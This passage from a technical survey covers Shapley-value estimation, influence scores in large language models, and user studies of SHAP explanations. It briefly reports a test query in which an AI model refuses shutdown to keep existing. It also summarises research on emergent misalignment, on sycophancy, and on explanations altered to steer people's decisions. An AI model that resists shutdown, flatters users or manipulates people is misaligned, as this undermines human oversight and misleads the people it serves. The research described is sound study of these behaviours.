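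In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so they knew exactly how each network worked. They also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks for comparison. The table shows the mean squared error of two ways of estimating Shapley values for the hand-built networks.

| What the network does | KernelSHAP | Permutation sampling |
|---|---|---|
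| Adds up weighted features | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Lets some features cancel others | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| Lets some features change the weights of others | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| AND | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| OR | 0.352 | 0.010 |

Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's larger errors to its use of a linear model to approximate a nonlinear network. This can't be the whole explanation, because KernelSHAP's regression gives the exact Shapley values for any model if it includes every coalition. Both methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap must come from how they compute it, most likely from sampling too few coalitions. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions, so a tester could evaluate them all.

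The smaller errors of permutation sampling may not be errors. For example, if a network gives x a weight of 1 when a category c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1, its output at x = 2 and c = 1 is 6. To define the right answer, Lee and colleagues first set x to 0, which lowers the output by 6, and then set c to 0, which changes nothing. So x gets 6 and c gets 0. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives x 4 and c 2. For features that cancel each other, they use the opposite order and remove the category first. Exact Shapley values fail both tests because the right answers depend on an arbitrary order, which the symmetry axiom is meant to prevent.

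For measuring computing error, it would be better to compare estimates with exact Shapley values, as Boetius and colleagues did with Verified SHAP.

Hand-built networks are also useful for exposing faulty software. One of Lee and colleagues' networks has features that shift the scores of all classes equally and so can't affect the prediction. DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's internal activity with its activity on a baseline input, should give these features no credit. The version in a popular software library gave them a lot of credit, with an average error of 62.9. The researchers found that the library applied a normalization step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. A lender using the faulty version could not have noticed the error from the explanations of its own model.

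Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama language model with about a billion parameters to give one fixed response whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". A good explanation of that response should give all the credit to this word. In the version they trained most heavily to respond to it, removing one token at a time gave the word a perfect score of 1, compared with 0.669 for permutation sampling and 0.135 for KernelSHAP.

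Sampling too few token orders can't explain the score of 0.669. If the response depended only on "Bumfuzzle", adding any other token would change nothing, and even a single random order would give that word all the credit. Other tokens must therefore have affected the response when much of the prompt was blank. Lee and colleagues had established how the model responds to complete prompts, but Shapley values also depend on its responses to prompts with most of the words missing, and they did not know the right answer for those.

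## What influence scores have found in large language models

Most developers can't afford to retrain a large language model even once to see what a document contributed. Researchers instead compute influence scores for a large sample of the training text, read the highest-scoring passages and judge whether they plausibly contributed to the model's output. Some then test that judgment by changing the training data.

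### Small and large models

Grosse and colleagues computed EK-FAC scores for four models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They searched the pretraining data, the general text a model learns from before fine-tuning, in two ways. In one search, they scored only passages that shared distinctive words with the query, which would miss passages related only in meaning. In the other, they scored at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, still only a fraction of the data.

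In one query, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which were used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which the computer Hal asks its crew why they can't stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Similarly, for a word problem about selling clips, a high-ranking passage for the smallest model described a legal dispute over clips on an elevator hoist, while the top two passages for the largest model worked through other math problems.

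Text in one language also had more influence on queries in another language when the model was larger. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

No single passage dominated any of these answers. A score of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. For the eight queries the researchers plotted for the largest model, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. When the query was a famous quotation, the top passages always contained that quotation, so the scores can detect obvious memorization. The researchers found no clear cases of memorization in the assistant's ordinary answers.

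The published examples are somewhat selective. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they did not know whether such scores were errors or real effects. This filter makes the remaining passages look more sensible, but it was applied to all the models, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between small and large ones. A more serious limitation is that they never retrained the large models to check the scores. The assistant's answers also came from a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four, so the scores help explain why a pretrained model assigns a high probability to such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it.

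### Word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this pattern, Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about the invented Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff, and computed how much each would influence a query that ended with Pfaff's name. Sentences that mentioned the office first had high scores, even when reworded, while sentences that began with the name had much lower scores. Deleting the office from the name-first sentences made no further difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone.

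The same effect appeared in translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, putting the Mandarin first in the most influential passages reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model represents the preceding words in its lower layers and predicts the next word in its upper layers. Learning to predict "president" after "Washington" would then change different parameters from those needed to predict "Washington" after "president". They caution that a model could still learn to connect the two orders over a full training run, and that influence scores might not capture this.

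### Procedures behind reasoning answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models solve simple mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. They computed EK-FAC scores for 5 million passages sampled from the pretraining data of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points. For each question, they then looked for the answer in the 500 most influential passages.

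| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the slope questions, the top passages often explained the method. A formula or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 passages for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A passage that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, which was rarely true of the factual questions. This correlation mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar to the slope questions but needed no reasoning.

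Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead retrieve worked answers from rare passages that the sample missed. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to steps in 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those passages did not reach the top 500. This argument is good for sums with small numbers but weaker for harder reasoning. They also retrained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing influential examples from its fine-tuning data. Accuracy fell more than when they removed examples chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the scores for fine-tuning but doesn't directly test the claim about pretraining.

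The figures for factual questions probably understate the link between answers and passages that state them. The researchers chose the questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and the scores measure influence on the model's answer even when it is wrong. There is no obvious reason why a passage with the right answer would support a wrong one. The larger model's lower figure may also reflect its more obscure questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened.

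Code was overrepresented both among the passages that most supported the models' reasoning and among those that most hindered it, so the results also don't show that adding more code to the training data would improve reasoning.

### Stating a fact and changing the answer

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem by searching all the pretraining data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text, and used TrackStar to score all 365 million passages for 5,415 factual queries.

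They compared the methods in two ways. First, they used a separate language model to check whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single top-ranked passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the average change over the top ten passages. BM25 is the keyword search described earlier, and Gecko compares texts by their meaning.

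| Method | Facts stated in the top ten | Change in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percent, compared with 0.90 percent for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

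### Two readings of the factual results

Influence scores may be bad at finding where a model learned a fact, or they may be right, and models learn facts from much more than the sentences that state them.

Some of TrackStar's results support the first reading. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top-ranked passage advertised a podcast about comics and films. Chang and colleagues report that such errors are fairly rare and often involve long or repetitive passages, whose small contributions can add up to a high score. But TrackStar does far better than chance. For about half of the facts, its top ten passages included one that stated the fact. If 1,000 passages in C4 stated a fact, ten passages chosen at random would include one of them about 0.003 percent of the time.

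Many of the other passages contained useful clues. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor also called Alemayehu. A model with no information about Shumye could still predict an Ethiopian city from the name. For the fact that one man's native language was Dutch, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. For facts mentioned between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent at least partly matched one of the two names in it. These results fit the second reading, as do the related sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found in their grammar tests.

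The one-step test seems to favor the second reading, but it partly repeats TrackStar's calculation. The effect of a small training step depends mainly on how well the passage's gradient lines up with the query's, which TrackStar also measures. This gives TrackStar an advantage over keyword search, though the result for the plain dot product shows that not every gradient method benefits.

The second weakness is that the extra step comes after training has ended. The model already answered about 71 percent of these queries correctly. The gradient from a word is roughly proportional to the gap between its probability and 1. If the model gave the last word of a fact a probability of 0.1 early in training and 0.99 at the end, the gradient from that word would be about 90 times weaker at the end. A sentence that taught the model the fact could therefore have almost no effect in the extra step.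 TrackStar gives every passage's gradient the same length, but a fact the model has already learned then makes up less of that gradient. Consistent with this, fewer of the top passages stated the fact when it was extremely common.

Both readings are therefore probably partly right. The scores predict fairly well which passages would change the finished model's answer, including many that don't state the fact, but they are less reliable evidence of how the model learned it. Researchers could test the two readings by retraining a smaller model twice, once without the passages that state a fact and once without an equal number of other top-ranked passages. Until that is done, keyword search is better for finding a source to cite, while influence scores are more useful for changing what a model outputs.

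Chang and colleagues also found that, as models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact. This may be because larger models depend less on guessing from names and associations, but the trend could also appear if the scores became less noisy.

### Influence on a trait

Developers often care more about a general trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, than about one answer. An ordinary influence score depends on the exact wording of the query, so it may favor training examples that share the query's incidental details. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the query's loss with a measure of the trait inside the model.

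Let *a* be the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer when it processes the query. Earlier work had found directions *v* for which the product *v* · *a* tends to be high when a text shows a trait such as "evil". Leaving out the factor 1/N, the new score for a training example z is

influence of z on the trait = −∇(*v* · *a*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The minus sign makes the score positive when the example strengthens the trait. The method still needs the Hessian and a gradient for every training example, so it is no faster than an ordinary influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds, compared with 1,161 for ordinary influence, and neither figure includes the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian.

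Two simpler methods save time by leaving out the Hessian and the parameter gradients. *Projection difference*, which took 142 seconds, measures how much more strongly the training response shows the trait than the model's own response does. *Vector filter* measures only the training response and took 57 seconds. If the training response scores 5 on the trait and the model's own response scores 4, projection difference gives 1 and vector filter gives 5, even though the example may teach the model little new.

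Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four data sets, each half harmless and half flawed, then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained. On every data set, choosing examples by Concept Influence changed the models' traits more predictably than choosing them by ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure-code data set produced an "evil" score of about 1 out of 100, while training on just the most influential examples produced a score about ten times as high. Vector filter sometimes failed completely when the flawed data were mathematical mistakes, which have little obvious connection to evil.

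On a real set of conversations written by people, vector filter, the method that needs the least computation, did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5 percent of the data that vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction score, but an evil score of only 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from using less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of training.

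Kowal and colleagues also grouped training examples by topic. For a query about revenge, ordinary influence ranked topics such as tax relief and food highly, whereas Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly. They report that the top topic's score under Concept Influence was nearly 2,000 times the top score under ordinary influence. This ratio means little, since ordinary influence measures a change in loss and Concept Influence measures a change in the model's internal activity.

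### Which bad advice matters most

It is harder to rank training examples when all of them are bad. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to test questions were misaligned. They computed EK-FAC scores for all the examples, removed a fifth of them and retrained with 12 random seeds:

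| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The influence scores therefore contained information that the classifier's ratings did not. In a separate test with half good and half bad advice, the classifier separated good from bad almost perfectly, and EK-FAC did so less well. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's behavior at least as much as filtering by the classifier.

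Paulo and colleagues' results are more encouraging than those of Luo and colleagues, who found that deleting influential examples had no reliable effect on how often models declined to answer. Paulo and colleagues removed 20 percent of the data, while Luo and colleagues removed 2.5 percent. Paulo and colleagues also built their query from the model's own answers, weighted by ratings from the same kind of judge that measured the outcome, so their scores matched the test more closely.

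The scores transferred poorly between models. For career and educational advice, the rankings from two models were sometimes negatively correlated, while rankings from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore can't safely compute scores on one model and use them to filter data for another. The researchers also could not explain what made an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples for these qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence score.

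### Behavior that is harder to trace

Other attempts in 2026 to trace unwanted behavior have been less successful, although most used simpler scores than influence functions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated internal features linked to misalignment. They found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

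Some behavior may also come from too many training examples to filter out. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), removing up to 60,000 examples selected with a probe of the model's internal activity barely reduced the model's tendency to agree with users. The same approach worked for other behaviors.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested gradient-based attribution in reinforcement learning using a planted cause. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, ignoring the behavior being traced, worked about as well. A high attribution score may therefore show only that the model learned a lot at that step, not that it learned the behavior in question.

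## Experiments with people who use Shapley explanations

A loan officer who sees SHAP scores next to a model's estimate may spot the model's mistakes more easily, or may simply trust the model more. To find out which, researchers have to compare people's decisions on similar cases with and without an explanation.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value in one interface

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran an experiment with eight value functions. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets: one of card payments from a real fraud-detection system, two of credit records, one on incomes and one on maternal health.

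Participants saw the model's risk score and the data on the case. Except in a control condition, they also saw an explanation, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short comments such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. The researchers assigned the value functions at random, did not tell participants which one they were seeing, and kept the layout the same, so any differences in responses between the value functions had to come from the Shapley values themselves.

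The study reports most effects as *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a reviewer without explanations feels strongly confident in 40 percent of cases, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise those odds to 1, or strong confidence in 50 percent of cases. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

The table's odds ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each explanation with no explanation, while those for clarity compare each explanation with the average explanation. The last two columns give the areas from deletion tests (lower is better) and insertion tests (higher is better). Both tests tracked the model's uncertainty here.

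| How unknown features get their values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, whole records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Marginal, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
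| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual (changes that would flip the prediction) | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Only records with certain model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

No value function reliably improved accuracy. The baseline of averages, the conditional rule and the counterfactual rule clearly raised confidence. According to the abstract, explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but the evidence for the other five value functions is weaker or absent. Explanations did not reliably save time, and the baseline of zeros made a typical review about 16 percent slower.

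The study can't rule out a modest effect on accuracy. For conditional scores, the reported standard error implies a 95 percent interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, that interval would put their accuracy with one between 67 and 81 percent.

Two of the three value functions that raised confidence also had poorly approximated scores. To produce scores quickly, the researchers trained a neural network for each value function, as FastSHAP does, and checked it against a long KernelSHAP calculation. The two methods agreed on the most important feature 90 percent of the time for the baseline of zeros, but only 63 percent for conditional scores and 53 percent for counterfactual ones. For the last two, reviewers apparently became more confident after seeing explanations that often put the wrong feature first. Oliveira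 e Silva and colleagues attribute the differences between explanations to the value functions and not to approximation error, which is hard to accept for conditional and counterfactual scores.

### Removal tests and clarity

No value function did best on every automatic measure. The last value function in the table had the best insertion area and concentrated its scores on a few features, but those scores were the most sensitive to small changes in the input. The baseline of zeros had the best deletion area, but deletion areas varied so much between data sets and models that most differences between them are uncertain.

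Reviewers were most confused by the two value functions with the best insertion areas, one of which also had the best deletion area. They found the version that draws each feature separately clearest, but it tied for the worst insertion area. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues then tested whether the automatic measures could predict clarity or confidence case by case, taking into account the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience. None of the measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence. They also report that reviewers were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that short explanations are easier to use.

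The results show that a lender can't use deletion and insertion tests to predict which explanations its staff will find clear. They don't show that the tests are bad measures of faithfulness, since an accurate account of an odd model may well look confusing. For the same reason, the high clarity rating of the separately drawn marginal scores doesn't make them more faithful.

The study covered only tabular data and controlled settings, and it did not follow people long enough to see whether they learn to use the scores better. Depending on the data set, only 10 to 38 percent of participants said they had relevant knowledge of the subject. Fraud analysts who saw the same kind of score every day for a year might respond differently.

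### Two fraud experiments with different results

Two earlier experiments, both involving the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used the same three professional analysts. The analysts reviewed online purchases that a model could not confidently approve or reject. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally explanations as well. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment, and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the second. In the table, "revenue lost" is the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost because of wrong decisions.

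| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |

In the 2021 experiment, analysts were less accurate when they saw the model's score, and adding SHAP explanations seems to have recovered most of the loss. But the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the experiment's unusual sample may have caused the loss in the first place. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with about 15 percent of those that analysts normally review. With the score, analysts approved about 78 percent of purchases, which would be reasonable in their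 normal work but guarantees many errors when half the purchases are fraudulent.

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the normal share of fraud, used 500 purchases per condition and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The model's score now made analysts faster and more accurate. Adding SHAP slowed them down and had no further benefit. Explanations that listed random features led to about the same losses as SHAP. The researchers suggest that the model relied on the same signals as the analysts, so the analysts learned little from the explanations.

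The slowdown may be partly due to the order of the explanations. Analysts saw SHAP explanations first, and may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the random ones. With only three analysts, the results may also depend on individual habits.

The second experiment also shows why accuracy can be the wrong measure. Because 15 percent of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85 percent of the time, which is more often than the real analysts were in any condition, but would catch no fraud. Measuring lost revenue avoids this problem because it accounts for the value of each purchase and the cost of each kind of error.

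### Benefits in medicine and elsewhere

The most favorable results for SHAP are about users' understanding. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 30 clinicians the output of a tool that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The clinicians interpreted marginal SHAP scores correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the version with the scores. This is good evidence that trained users can read a SHAP display, but the study did not measure whether they made better diagnoses.

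People's ratings of an explanation are poor evidence of whether it improves their decisions. In the second fraud experiment, analysts rated their information as high quality in 64 percent of cases with SHAP and 54 percent with the score alone, yet their decisions were no better. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, similarly found that among 86 intensive-care doctors, those who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the AI's advice more closely. An AI recommendation shifted the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 milliliters an hour, or 85 when it came with a list of important features. Because there is no agreed correct dose for these patients, the experiment could measure only the AI's influence on prescriptions, not their accuracy.

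Other kinds of explanation have improved decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that explanations raised experts' performance by 7.7 percentage points in a manufacturing task and 4.7 points in a medical one, compared with the same AI without explanations. The paper attributes the gains to experts being able to check how the AI reached its prediction. It did not test SHAP, but it shows that the disappointing fraud results don't apply to every explanation or task. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the expert had overlooked and can verify.

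The study closest to the loan example is *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), in which 288 people each decided on eight loan requests. Feature-based explanations did not make their decisions more accurate than other forms of AI assistance did.

Presentation can also account for differences between studies. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compared SHAP with a method that removes one feature at a time. The participants, who were members of the public and medical students, said they understood and trusted the other method more, but this seems to be mainly because they preferred text to charts. A study that changes the method and the format together can't separate their effects, which is why Oliveira e Silva and colleagues kept their interface fixed.

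Even if an explanation clearly improves people's decisions, it may not be faithful to the model. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used a model of how people respond to explanations to alter them. On three of the four tasks reported, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the altered explanations than with SHAP or LIME, another feature-attribution method. A lender that cared only about its staff's accuracy might prefer the altered explanations, but an applicant who was refused a loan and asked what the model had done would get a misleading answer.

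### Over-reliance

People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong outputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of this risk because reviewers' confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy, but their main results don't directly show over-reliance. Reviewers might have been too cautious before, in which case some extra confidence would do no harm. A direct test would compare how often people follow the model's mistakes with and without an explanation.

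Overall accuracy can stay the same even when explanations lead people to accept more of a model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 84 of its correct estimates and overrules 6 of its 10 errors, and so makes 90 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 88 correct estimates but overrules only 2 errors. The total is still 90, but the officer now misses 8 of the model's errors instead of 4.

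*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) reports signs that letting clinicians explore an explanation made less experienced users less skeptical when they should have been skeptical. The exploratory interface also raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy. Average performance did not reveal the risk because most of the AI's predictions were correct.

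Explanations written by language models can be especially persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) analyzed more than 6,000 decisions and found that the type of explanation changed how often people followed the AI but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an August 2026 study in which such explanations increased confidence even when the model was wrong. Clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view, so a lender could ask its staff to record their own judgment before seeing the model's.

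These findings are about written explanations, and it is unclear how far they apply to a bar chart of SHAP scores. They are most relevant to systems that turn the scores into sentences, such as the interface Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used.

### Showing people influential training examples

There is much less evidence on how people use influence scores. *RelatIF* (2020) mentions a 2019 experiment that showed people influential training examples alongside a prediction and measured their trust in the model. *DIVINE* (2021) asked ten people to compare sets of influential clothing images chosen by different methods. The participants judged which images were more diverse, how trustworthy the images seemed and which helped them understand a misclassified image. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, and trust and perceived usefulness were poor guides to performance in the studies of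 feature explanations.

In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked what users would want from explanations based on training data. They interviewed ten people who work with machine learning in areas such as health care and human resources, then surveyed 31 model developers. They found that developers were the most likely users, mainly for debugging, and generally preferred scores for groups of training examples to scores for single ones. Group scores are also easier to test by retraining.

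In a sound experiment, researchers could plant errors in a training set and ask developers to find them using influence scores, keyword search or randomly chosen examples. The random examples would matter as much as they did in the fraud study, because a developer who looks through any list of old loans might find a bad record by luck.
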